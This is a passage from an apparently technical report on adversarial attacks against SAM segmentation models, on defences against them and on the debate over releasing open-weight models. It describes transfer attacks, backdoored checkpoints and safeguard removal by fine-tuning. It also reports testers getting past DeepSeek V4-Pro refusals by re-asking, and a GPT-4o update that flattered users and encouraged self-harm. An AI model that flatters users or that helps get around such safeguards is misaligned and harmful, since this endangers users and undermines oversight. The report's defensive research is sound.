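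In one comparison, ordinary fine-tuning gave 62.8% accuracy on clean images. Standard adversarial training gave 22.2%, and TRADES, a method that balances clean accuracy against robustness, gave 50.8%. Gen-AF reached 68.7% on clean images and at least 62.3% under five universal attacks with a perturbation budget of 10/255. In a separate test, Gen-AF took 21 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 61 for fine-tuning with TRADES.

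The encoder needed a low learning rate. Accuracy after the first stage was 77.8% with a rate of 0.0001, but only 24.5% with a rate of 0.01. A low rate normally keeps a model close to the public encoder, which may be why the road model described earlier remained so vulnerable. Gen-AF's results suggest that small changes to the weights can make a model harder to attack if the training images include altered ones.

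These numbers warrant caution, partly because averages hide some severe failures. One Gen-AF model scored 84.4% on clean images and 14.2% under an attack called PAP. In another case, Gen-AF raised clean accuracy from 77% to 91%, but adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, so the undefended model may have been poorly trained. Gen-AF also cut the success rate of a planted backdoor from 98.6% to 3.2% on one dataset, but only to 30.7% on another, so it can't replace the checks on a downloaded checkpoint.

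The attacks all used public encoders. An attacker who knew about Gen-AF could apply it to the public encoder with another dataset, then compute perturbations on the resulting encoder. Zhou, Li and colleagues don't report testing this. Anyone applying Gen-AF to SAM would need to include that attack in their tests and replace the classification loss with one for masks.

### When the adaptive attack is weaker than the fixed one

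Wang and colleagues, who created the UCD perturbation for SAM 3, also tested defences against it. In one, they froze the image and text encoders and fine-tuned the layers that detect objects and judge whether a concept is present. They trained on both clean images and images carrying the UCD pattern. They also included phrases for things not in the picture, so that the model couldn't improve simply by reporting every concept as present.

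A second defence was to prompt SAM 3 for the same object in four ways and merge the outputs. The table gives the average precision (AP) of the masks for both defences.

| Version of SAM 3 | Clean | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.4 | 18.7 | Same as fixed |
| Fine-tuned detection layers | 60.6 | 20.8 | 32.3 |
| Four paraphrased prompts | 16.6 | 2.0 | Not reported |

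Fine-tuning the detection layers did not reduce clean AP, but it gave little protection against the attack. The old pattern still reduced AP to 20.8, two points above the undefended model, and the cgF1 score under that pattern fell from 20.5 to 17.2. This is consistent with the result for classifiers, where training only the final layer also failed. The frozen encoder still produces corrupted features, so the layers after it receive little usable information.

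Wang and colleagues recomputed the UCD pattern on the fine-tuned model and got an AP of 32.3. Strangely, this adaptive attack is weaker than the original pattern, computed before the defence existed, which gives an AP of 20.8. An attacker who knows about the defence can still use the original pattern, so the AP under the strongest adaptive attack must be 20.8 or lower.

The most likely explanation is that the adaptive attack's search stopped too early or got stuck before it found the best pattern. The original UCD pattern came from only 200 updates with a random start. Fine-tuning may have made the loss harder to search without removing the weakness, so the same amount of searching found a less damaging pattern. The next steps would be to start from the old pattern, try several random starts, and continue until the damage stops increasing.

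A developer who sees this result should report 20.8 as the score under attack. Reporting 32.3 because it comes from the "adaptive" test would overstate the defence's gain as 13.6 points instead of 2.1. The developer can quickly check for a broken attack by raising the budget to a very large value, such as 64/255. Any working attack should then nearly destroy the output. If it doesn't, the attack is probably faulty, and the result isn't good evidence that the model is robust.

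### Changing the image or the prompt

Blurring, compressing or adding noise to an image before the model sees it might disrupt a perturbation. It also removes detail that the model needs, so Wang and colleagues left such methods out of their tests.

Zhou, Li and colleagues tried nineteen kinds of image alteration on their classifiers, including noise, blur and JPEG compression. At the highest strength, none brought the success rate of AdvEncoder, one of the attacks, below 40%. Simulated fog and snow lowered accuracy on clean images by more than 50 points even at the lowest strength.

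The AdvPCS tests on SAM 3 and SAM 3.1 used simulated splashes and changes in colour saturation as defences. As the alterations got stronger, average IoU on clean images fell from about 70 to 40, while IoU under attack stayed below 15. The existing attack pattern defeated both defences, so it didn't need to be recomputed. But neither alteration is designed to remove a perturbation, so the tests don't show whether JPEG compression or careful resizing would help SAM 3. A developer whose pipeline already compresses or resizes images should measure the effect of those steps, because they add no extra processing.

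The paraphrased prompts were an attempt to vary the other input, the text. For "dog", the system also used the prompts "a photo of dog", "all dog" and "the visible dog". It merged overlapping masks and kept those whose average score passed the usual threshold of 0.5.

This cut AP on clean images from 59.4 to 16.6, below the 18.7 that the undefended model scored under attack. But the drop in AP caused by the attack shrank from 40.7 points to 14.5, so a developer who reported only that drop could make the defence look successful.

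SAM 3 should handle "a photo of dog" well, so the rule for merging the answers may be part of the cause, and another rule might do less harm. But changing the rule probably wouldn't fix the main problem, because all four phrases rely on the same image features, and rewording the prompt doesn't repair those features.

### Guarantees for individual pixels

A test can show only that the attacks someone tried have failed, whereas a certified defence comes with a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer.

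The main method for large networks is randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each and runs the model on all of them. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes the version for segmentation, in which each pixel takes the label that wins the vote if its share exceeds a threshold τ. Otherwise the system gives no answer for that pixel. For the pixels it does label, the guarantee extends to a radius of:

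R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share of votes into a number of standard deviations. The guarantee holds only with high probability, because the system estimates each share from a limited number of copies.

The guarantee is weak for SAM because its images are large and R limits the total size of a perturbation across the whole image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and τ is 0.75. Then Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.674, and R is about 0.17. A SAM image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about 3.1 million values, and changing each one by 8/255 gives a total size of 0.0314 × √3,145,728, or about 56, which is roughly 330 times R. If the change were spread evenly over the image, the guarantee would cover only about a fortieth of one brightness level per value, which is too small for an ordinary image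 file to store.

Stronger noise would increase R, but σ = 0.25 already equals 64 of the 255 brightness levels. That is enough to spoil many masks unless the developer retrains the model on noisy images. Smoothing is also slow. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) explains that certifying every pixel separately takes too many noisy copies, so the standard method leaves uncertain pixels unlabelled. SAM has to run its encoder, the part of the model that needs the most computation, on each copy.

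Researchers are still working on guarantees that take less computation. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) compares another statistical method with smoothing on street scenes. There seems to be no published certificate for SAM. If one appeared, a developer would still have to check that it covered the attacks they were worried about. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that certified robustness doesn't yet make a model secure.

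### Filtering the masks in a video

Objects in a video usually move gradually, so a system can reject masks that change suddenly. Wang and colleagues tested a filter that kept an object only if its median score over several recent frames passed the threshold and its mask overlapped enough with the last accepted one. As in their earlier video test, they measured results only on the clean frames after the altered ones.

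| Altered frames | No filter, clean → attacked | With filter, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| First 1 | 47.5 → 43.5 | 31.4 → 28.9 |
| First 7 | 48.3 → 43.0 | 31.4 → 30.9 |
| First 14 | 53.9 → 43.6 | 38.3 → 37.2 |

With 14 altered frames, the attack lowered the model's score by 10.4 points without the filter and by 1.1 with it. But in every row of the results, the filtered model did worse on clean video than the unfiltered model did under attack. The filter was rejecting many correct masks, so the attack had fewer left to spoil. A looser filter might reduce performance on clean video less, and using the filter only to raise an alarm would leave the masks intact.

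A gentler option is to make the model rely less on stored frames in which it had little confidence. Gebremedhin and colleagues did this with SAM 2.1, which raised tracking quality under attack from 0.420 to 0.476. Combining it with the RobustSAM method raised quality to 0.532, recovering about a quarter of what was lost to the attack. The share of frames in which the tracker drifted to the wrong place fell from 10.8% to 8.5%.

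### Protecting the system around the model

A perturbation is harmless if the attacker can't get it into an image that the model processes. The defence studies described above all assume that the altered image has already reached the model, so they don't test the measures in this part. The reasons for using these measures come from how the attacks work and from ordinary security practice.

A hospital can detect tampering with its scans by having the scanner, or a computer next to it, attach a digital signature to each one. The machine that runs the model checks the signature immediately before processing the file. If someone has changed the image in the archive or on the network, even by one pixel, the check fails. It doesn't protect against someone who controls the signing computer, or against software that alters the image after the check. It also can't verify scans from another clinic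 unless that clinic signs them too.

A mapping service can do the same with tiles from its provider, or compare stored tiles with fresh copies. Photographs that strangers upload are harder to verify. A signature would show who sent a photograph, but the sender may be the attacker. The service could process uploads separately and require a second source to confirm a change before it adds or removes a road.

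Defenders can look for a universal perturbation by averaging many images. If pixel values at one position typically vary by 60 levels between images, the average over 1,000 images varies by only about 2, so a fixed pattern of 8 levels would stand out if it were in the same position in every image. Averaging wouldn't reveal a perturbation computed separately for each image, or one added to only a few images.

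A system can run a second segmentation model on the same image and flag the image for human review when the two masks disagree. This helps only if the models don't fail on the same images, so the second should not come from the SAM family. Gebremedhin and colleagues used one SAM 2.1-based tracker to alter the first frame of videos, then tested the altered videos on other such trackers, whose tracking quality fell to between 0.076 and 0.192. Several of these trackers have mechanisms to avoid confusing one object with another, but they share SAM 2.1's encoder.

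An encoder unrelated to SAM's should be safer. In the CLIP experiment described earlier, an attack that nearly always worked on one encoder rarely worked on three others. The training data may matter too. Zhou, Li and colleagues found that perturbations were easier to defend against when they came from encoders trained on a different dataset. For organ segmentation, a small network trained from scratch on the hospital's own scans would differ from SAM in both encoder and training data.

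An attacker who has or can imitate both models can still compute one perturbation to fool the pair. Comparing the models also produces false alarms. If they disagree on 5% of clean scans and the hospital processes 200 a day, staff will have ten extra scans to check daily. A developer should set the disagreement threshold using clean images, then measure how many altered images the check catches, including images altered to fool both models.

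**Human review.** A clinician who checks every mask may still miss small errors, especially after seeing hundreds of correct outlines. The reviewer could outline a random sample of scans before seeing the model's masks, which would make plausible errors easier to notice. To test this review, the developer can mix altered scans into a trial and measure how many the reviewers catch and how long they take. Reviewers should not know which scans are altered, and the trial has to stay separate from patient care.

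For a hospital with a closed archive, signatures and access controls are the best place to start, since they also stop someone from deleting or swapping scans. A public mapping service can't restrict its input in the same way, so it depends more on a second model and on checking important changes.

### The minimum evaluation report

The clean score should always appear beside the score under attack, because a defence can narrow the gap between them by making the model worse on clean images. On VOC, RobustSAM gained 28.6 points under attack and lost 6.2 points on clean images when prompted with a box. It would therefore raise the average score only if more than about 18% of all images were under attack. On SA-1B, the figure would be about 42%. A hospital might accept the loss even if attacks were rarer, if one missed tumour mattered far more than many slightly worse outlines.

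The same images, prompts and score should run through every test, and the tests should cover the whole pipeline, including any resizing, filtering and second model. Applied to SAM 3 with the fine-tuned detection layers, a minimum report would look like this:

| What to report | SAM 3 with fine-tuned detection layers |
|---|---|
| Clean score, before and after the defence | AP 59.4 → 60.6; cgF1 50.3 → 48.9 |
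| Fixed attack, before and after | AP 18.7 → 20.8; cgF1 20.5 → 17.2 |
| Adaptive attack on the defended model | AP 32.3; cgF1 22.7. Weaker than the fixed attack, so the search needs repeating. |
| Score to quote under attack | The lowest found: AP 20.8 and cgF1 17.2 |
| Budgets | 8/255. Results at 2/255, 4/255 and 16/255 are missing. |
| Effort behind the adaptive attack: updates, random starts, and whether more would do further damage | Not reported |
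| Cost of the defence: training time, extra time per image, false alarms | Not reported |

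## The arguments for and against releasing foundation models with open weights

A hospital can sign its scans and retrain its encoder, but it can't stop an attacker from using SAM, because Meta has published the weights. Other companies must decide whether to publish theirs whenever they finish a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data so that people can adapt it to many tasks.

A company can keep a foundation model private, or sell access through an API, a service that runs the model on the company's own computers and returns only the output. It can also let approved researchers examine the model, or publish the weights. In a staged release, the company starts with limited access and widens it gradually.

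Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accept that openness has done more good than harm for most software and AI so far, but argue that some future models will be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, reply that the critical question is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do, and that there is little evidence of it. The two groups disagree less than this suggests. Seger, Bommasani and two of Bommasani's co-authors later co-wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which lists 16 unsolved problems.

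### The case for openness

Anyone can test an open model without asking the company that made it. Most of what researchers know about SAM's weaknesses comes from people who downloaded the weights and computed gradients on them. Similarly, Casper and colleagues write that the release of DeepSeek R1, a language model, let independent groups do safety research on a model close to the best available.

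Seger and colleagues reply that companies could give researchers and auditors special access to a model without publishing it. That would allow much of the same testing, but the company would choose the researchers and set the conditions, and it has little reason to invite its harshest critics.

Kapoor and Bommasani (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, support openness but caution that open weights are enough for only some kinds of research. A researcher who wants to know why a model fails, for example, may also need its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with full details of the training data. Meta did publish the original SAM's training images, which helped researchers but also, as VeSCA showed, attackers.

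Privacy is the benefit that matters most to a hospital, because a model on the hospital's own computers doesn't send scans to anyone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that the provider of an open model can't change or withdraw it once people are using it. That stability helps anyone who has to validate a medical system, since an unannounced update could invalidate months of testing.

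A hospital that runs the model locally has to look after the model's security itself. Local use is also realistic only for organisations with suitable hardware. Meta's largest open language model has 816 billion parameters, and running it at a desk takes two Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each. SAM 3 runs on one GPU, so the privacy argument is stronger for SAM than for the models most often discussed in the debate.

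Open models are often cheaper too. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, says in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that they can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. In AISI's tests, one long run of a simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with either of two closed models from Anthropic, $46 with the open GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. Low prices help people whose work has no commercial market, such as the broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori in Mozilla's report, but they also help attackers.

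Companies also have financial reasons for their positions. James (2026) reports in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of the signatories sells access to a closed frontier model (one of the most advanced models at a given time), and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign. Chipmakers and cloud operators earn money when other people run models, so the position they signed suits their business and may or may not suit the public.

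The broadest argument for open weights is that they would spread control of AI more widely. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that a few institutions should control it, and calls for "balance of power as the foundation of safety". Seger and colleagues also worry about concentrated control but suggest other remedies, including democratic oversight of decisions about development and release.

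Open weights also leave users dependent on whoever trains the next model. According to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), more than 20 Chinese open models would have outranked the best Western one in October 2026 if Meta and the start-up Reflection had not just announced new models. Developers who have SAM 3 can keep using it indefinitely, but Meta alone will decide whether its successor is open.

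### The case against

The main objection to releasing open weights is that nobody can recall them. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than three million downloads a month. Taking down the official page would make the model harder to find, but existing copies would still work.

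AISI counts the stability of open-weight models as a benefit, but a company that guarantees a hospital permanent access to its model also gives up the power to withdraw that model from criminals.

Staged release helps in part, because a company can look for problems while it still controls the model. But a trial period finds only the problems people think to look for before it ends. UMI-GRAT appeared the year after SAM's release, so a six-month trial might have missed the danger to private adaptations.

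The next objection is that users can remove safeguards. Language models have two main kinds of safeguard. One is a filter outside the model that blocks dangerous requests or answers, and someone running their own copy can leave it out. The other is training that teaches the model to refuse, which further training can undo. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. They add that altered open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

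Some open models have few safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Defenders of openness can point out that closed models have this problem too. Casper and colleagues agree that clever prompts can defeat the safeguards of either kind of model, but attackers can also change an open model's weights directly, which is more powerful than prompting.

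A better reply would be to build models that never learn the dangerous material, since users can't unlock knowledge a model doesn't have. Developers can try this by filtering the training data, with mixed results so far. Several groups have greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats. One group's filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training, although it also removed many harmless documents. But a filter applied to gpt-oss did little. Hacking is a harder case, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

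Filtering also can't stop someone from later teaching the model the material that was filtered out. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic goal is to make undoing them slow and expensive. Testing the finished model is therefore not enough for a company preparing a release. Seger and colleagues recommend that risk assessments also consider what the model could do after someone has fine-tuned it for misuse.

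A company that sells access through an API can check who its customers are, look for signs of misuse and close accounts. It can do none of this when the model runs on someone else's computer. Bommasani and colleagues reply that some risks are easier to control at a later step. For example, a person spreading false stories still needs a social media platform, which can remove the posts. This works where someone oversees that step and can act in time.

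Defenders may have little time to respond, as an example from computer security shows. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a study in which the open model GLM-5.3 took fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but users had not yet received, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Installing updates promptly, the usual downstream defence, does not protect users in the period when an attack is ready but the update is not.

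The last objection, that flaws spread to every adaptation, applies most directly to SAM. Openness tends to help defenders of ordinary software, because many people look for faults and a fix is easy to copy. Seger and colleagues expect this benefit to be smaller for advanced AI models, because finding a safety flaw takes a lot of work, fixing it may not be straightforward, and the original developer can't make anyone install the fix.

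A security fix for SAM would be hard to install. If Meta published a version that resisted perturbations, a hospital using LoRA could not just replace the old encoder, because it had trained its LoRA matrices to correct the old weights. It would have to fine-tune the new model, test it on patients' scans and perhaps seek approval again. Many hospitals would put this off, and some might never hear of the new version.

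A closed base model would still pass its flaws to every company that adapted it through an API, but the provider could replace the model for all of them at once. Google could do this with Gmail's file-type model because it ran the system itself. However, a forced replacement could break an adaptation that had been working well.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open models affects how much time defenders have to prepare. If a closed model develops a dangerous new skill and open models catch up six months later, defenders have about six months. The latest estimates of the lag run from about three to seven months, depending on the skill and the method.

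| Estimate | What was compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Best open model, general ability | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Best US open model, general ability | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average since January, general ability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, 16 October 2026 | Best open model, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |

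Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat its score on a general index. The best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had since scored 368. The best US open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323.

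The figure depends on the day of measurement. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that because no better open model appeared. The figure is also a minimum, since companies may have stronger unreleased models.

The gap has both widened and narrowed since 2024. In Raschka's data, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out that year, DeepSeek R1 was 130, and Kimi K3 was 95. Epoch AI put the average gap at around three months in October 2025 and later put it at four months for the first part of 2026. A company planning a release therefore can't assume that open models are about to catch up.

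In cybersecurity, AISI did find that the gap had narrowed, from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier on short hacking tasks. On long attacks against simulated company networks, it only matched one released about seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also had no active defenders, so the results don't show how the models would do against a well-protected company.

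Epoch AI's October figure is near the top of AISI's range, but the two used different tests and different versions of GLM, so this is not evidence that the gap widened again. Both figures predate Kimi K3.1 Pro, which may have changed the gap.

### What Meta publishes now

Meta no longer publishes all its best models. Its most advanced language model, Muse Wonder, is closed. Alexandr Wang, who speaks for the company on AI, says Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

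The weights of one version of Muse Spark are public. Meta's recent steps towards open release began in August 2026 with Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model derived from Muse Spark. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reported on Zuckerberg's essay the same month. When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

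On 15 October, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which anyone can download from Hugging Face and several cloud services. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) explains that it is version 1.2 with extra safety training, intended to make it resist misuse without external filters. Muse Spark Open and version 1.3 are different models built on the same base model.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model had strong safeguards in every risk category measured and met the company's own thresholds for release. Meta supplied code for fine-tuning it on the same day, which helps honest developers but also gives others a convenient way to train the safeguards out. Whether the release was wise therefore depends more on what a determined user can turn the model into than on how it behaves as published.

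Meta's practice is now close to the 2023 proposal by Seger and colleagues to release most models openly and restrict the most capable. It fits less well with Zuckerberg's essay, or with his suggestion in a podcast, which Kitson also reports, that competitors keeping their most powerful models secret could be dangerous. SAM 3 and SAM 3.1 are outside this dispute because Meta published both.

### What governments have decided

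The US government considered restricting open weights and decided against it. In a July 2024 report, the NTIA, an agency that advises the president on telecommunications, compared three options: restricting the weights of dual-use models, monitoring them and preparing to act, or promoting openness. It chose monitoring, and recommended that officials collect and evaluate evidence and, if a serious risk emerges, respond with measures that could include restricting access.

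The NTIA's decision not to recommend limits rested mainly on uncertainty. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the report's statement that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult". The report found only that nobody had shown enough danger to justify limits at the time, though people sometimes cite it as a finding that open weights are safe. Its plan also depended on the government noticing new dangers quickly, and the NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks. Even with that capacity, a restriction would affect only later releases.

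The Trump administration moved closer to the third option. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 lets developers decide how to release their models and calls for federal support for open ones, partly so that American open models become the world's standard.

In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models during the 30 days before release. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, describes the testing framework that followed in August. Companies may volunteer closed US models for testing if the models have the most advanced hacking abilities. The framework leaves out US open-weight models, though the government might test them later if their abilities increase sharply. These details come from people who spoke to the US press, because the White House did not plan to publish the framework.

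The exemption is hard to reconcile with the argument about recall. A company can repair a closed model after release, so testing beforehand matters more for an open one. The best defence of the exemption is that closed models are more capable, so a new danger should appear in them first. But officials would learn from this only that open models may soon have the same ability, not which open model has it.

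Chinese open models raise a separate problem for the US government. An official panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which limits what US companies can export to them. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). By mid-October there was still no general ban on Chinese open models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower approach that includes bans on government purchases. Neither measure would remove copies people already have.

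Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some documentation requirements, unless they pose a systemic risk. Kitson presents Muse Spark Open as a release that fits these rules, but its licence limits commercial use, so it may not count as open source under the Act.

It may also be too large. The Act presumes a systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters active at one time and by the number of tokens, the word fragments on which a model trains. Muse Spark Open has 42 billion active parameters, so it would cross the line at about 40 trillion tokens:

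6 × 42 billion × 40 trillion ≈ 10²⁵

Meta's announcement doesn't include the number of tokens. If the model exceeded the threshold, Meta would have the same duties as the maker of a closed model and could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaching them.

Rules that never mention open weights can still burden open developers more than closed ones. Bommasani and colleagues make this point about policy proposals in general in *Considerations for governing open foundation models* (*Science*, 2024). Their earlier paper names liability for downstream harm as one of the proposals most likely to do damage. A closed provider that faces liability can monitor its customers and cut off the dangerous ones, but an open developer would be liable for what strangers do with its model, and the only sure way to avoid that risk would be not to publish. Supporters of liability might answer that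 they want this incentive for dangerous models, but it is difficult to write a rule that doesn't also discourage the release of harmless ones.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that open weights benefit research and business, especially for people with few resources. It also warns that developers can't recall released weights, that safeguards are easier to remove from them, and that people can use them where nobody is monitoring their use.

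### Misuse gets most of the attention

Almost all of this debate is about people who would use a language model to do harm. Seger and colleagues spend about four pages on malicious use and about one on unresolved flaws that spread with a model. Three of the five research areas that Casper and colleagues set out concern harmful tampering. They also point out that when many developers in turn change a model and pass it on, a single bad actor has more chances to plant a backdoor. A tampered SAM checkpoint poses a similar danger. Perturbations computed on a public base model get much less attention.

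The danger from open weights usually comes from the person running the model, but an attack on an adapted SAM targets that person. The attacker uses another copy of the model to prepare an image. This changes how much each argument for and against open weights matters.

| Argument | Misuse of a language model | Attack on a model adapted from SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can recall the weights | Dangerous skills stay available | The surrogate stays available for as long as anyone uses a model built on it |
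| Users can remove safeguards | A central problem | Hardly matters, since SAM needs no forbidden skill to serve as a surrogate |
| Nobody can monitor use | Misuse may leave no record | Preparing the image leaves no record, but the attacker still has to deliver it |
| Flaws spread to adaptations | A secondary concern in most of the debate | The main problem |
| Outsiders can test the model | They can look for dangerous skills | Developers can measure the weakness they have inherited |
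| Users can run the model privately | Users keep their data, but so do criminals | Hospitals keep their scans and control who submits images |

Current policy also uses the wrong criteria if the concern is attacks on adaptations. The White House framework selects models by their hacking capabilities, and the EU's strictest rules depend largely on training compute, so neither would cover SAM. The European Commission's guidelines reserve the term "general-purpose" mostly for models that generate language, images or video, so SAM, which outlines objects, probably isn't subject to Article 53.

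How much harm such an attack could do depends on who has built on the model. An attack on a modest image encoder used in hundreds of medical systems could do more harm than one on a more capable language model that nobody has adapted. A company that took this risk seriously would ask before release how many people were likely to build on the model, and for what.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to have protection where appropriate against poisoned data, tampered pre-trained components and adversarial examples. That duty falls on the company that makes the medical system, even if the weakness came from someone else's base model. This is reasonable, because only that company knows how images reach the system and what a wrong mask would do, but it can't repair the public encoder for everyone else.

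Meta could do more about the shared part, for instance by publishing the results of transfer attacks along with the weights. It would also need to know whom to warn about a new flaw. Casper and colleagues want better methods for tracing where open models go and how people use them. They are concerned with risks such as misuse, but the same methods could help Meta find a hospital whose model is derived from SAM.

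## Whether releasing SAM added risk, and what its licence can control

An attacker can use public SAM to prepare altered images, but this alone doesn't show that Meta made anyone less safe by publishing it. The attacker might have done nearly as well with another model. In February 2024, Kapoor and Bommasani proposed a method for working out the difference. For each threat, an assessor takes six steps:

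1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without the open model.
3. List the defences that exist without it.
4. Look for evidence that the open model adds risk.
5. Judge how easily new defences could deal with the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and Bommasani tried the method on two threats and got opposite answers. They judged the added risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had long made these with Photoshop, but open image generators made it much easier for those with no skill, and there were documented victims. They judged the added risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws, since they knew of no criminal who had succeeded with an open model and attackers already had good tools. Open models have since become much better at related work,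 as the $1,000 attacks on Firefox show, so such assessments can go out of date quickly.

Few studies take all six steps. Kapoor and Bommasani checked seven earlier analyses of misuse and found six incomplete. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't compare open models systematically with what is already available. No one seems to have published an assessment of this kind for SAM, so the evidence has to come from experiments designed for other purposes.

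### Attacks on adapted models without public weights

In the first threat, an attacker computes a perturbation on public SAM and gets the altered image into a system built on it. UMI-GRAT and VeSCA show that such perturbations work in the laboratory. The second step of the method is harder because it requires imagining that Meta had kept the weights private and offered SAM only through an API.

An attacker could still query the adapted model itself, as they can now. Querying might work on a road-mapping service that lets anyone open an account, but not on a closed hospital system.

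Attackers could also build an imitation of SAM by sending many images to Meta's API, collecting the masks and training their own model on them. Meta would have a record of the calls and could close the account. But Meta also published SAM's training images and masks, so an attacker could skip the API. *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation* (Lu, Yang and Wang, 2024) reports that FastSAM, a faster model that takes similar prompts, used only 2% of that dataset. Keeping the weights private while publishing the data would therefore still have let attackers build an imitation, though attacks developed on it might transfer poorly to SAM.

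The easiest option for an attacker without SAM would be to download an unrelated open encoder and use it as the surrogate. If that worked as well as SAM, withholding SAM would have achieved little. A few experiments provide some evidence on whether it does.

In the test described earlier, a perturbation computed on an image classifier removed only some of SAM's masks. Zhang and colleagues call the test preliminary and give an example instead of measurements. *TranSegPGD* (2023) computed perturbations on PSPNet, an older segmentation network, and reports that its method transferred to SAM better than three standard attacks, but it gives the SAM results only as a chart.

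The most informative numbers come from *DarkLLM*, which trains a language model to turn written instructions into perturbations. The table gives attack success rates (%) on the large version of SAM 2 with box prompts.

| Attack | Surrogates | ADE20K | COCO | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Transfer | CLIP models | 3.3 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| AnyAttack | CLIP models | 2.6 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| DarkSAM | Original SAM | 2.0 | 1.4 | 6.5 |
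| DarkLLM | CLIP models, original SAM and MobileSAM | 24.8 | 19.2 | 30.9 |

X-Transfer succeeded between 49% and 84% of the time on CLIP models but hardly affected SAM 2, which suggests that an attacker with only CLIP would struggle against SAM 2. The table can't show how much of the gap between X-Transfer and DarkLLM comes from having SAM, because the two attacks also have different goals. X-Transfer tries to break the match between an image and its caption, while DarkLLM also trains directly against SAM's masks.

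The DarkSAM attack in the table used the original SAM as its surrogate, yet it did no better than the CLIP attacks on two of the three datasets. An attacker with an older SAM evidently also needs a method that transfers well between encoders. SAM 2 is also a public general-purpose model, so none of these figures measures an attack on a private adaptation.

*TranSegPGD* gives a better idea of what an unrelated surrogate can do under good conditions, although it did not attack SAM. This table shows average IoU on PASCAL VOC when the surrogate was PSPNet with a ResNet-50 encoder and the attack was the standard momentum method with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

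| Target | What it shares with the surrogate | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3 with ResNet-50 | Encoder design | 78.2 | 5.9 |
| PSPNet with ResNet-101 | Decoder design | 79.1 | 29.7 |
| Segformer | Neither | 77.2 | 43.6 |
| Segmenter | Neither | 78.5 | 54.5 |

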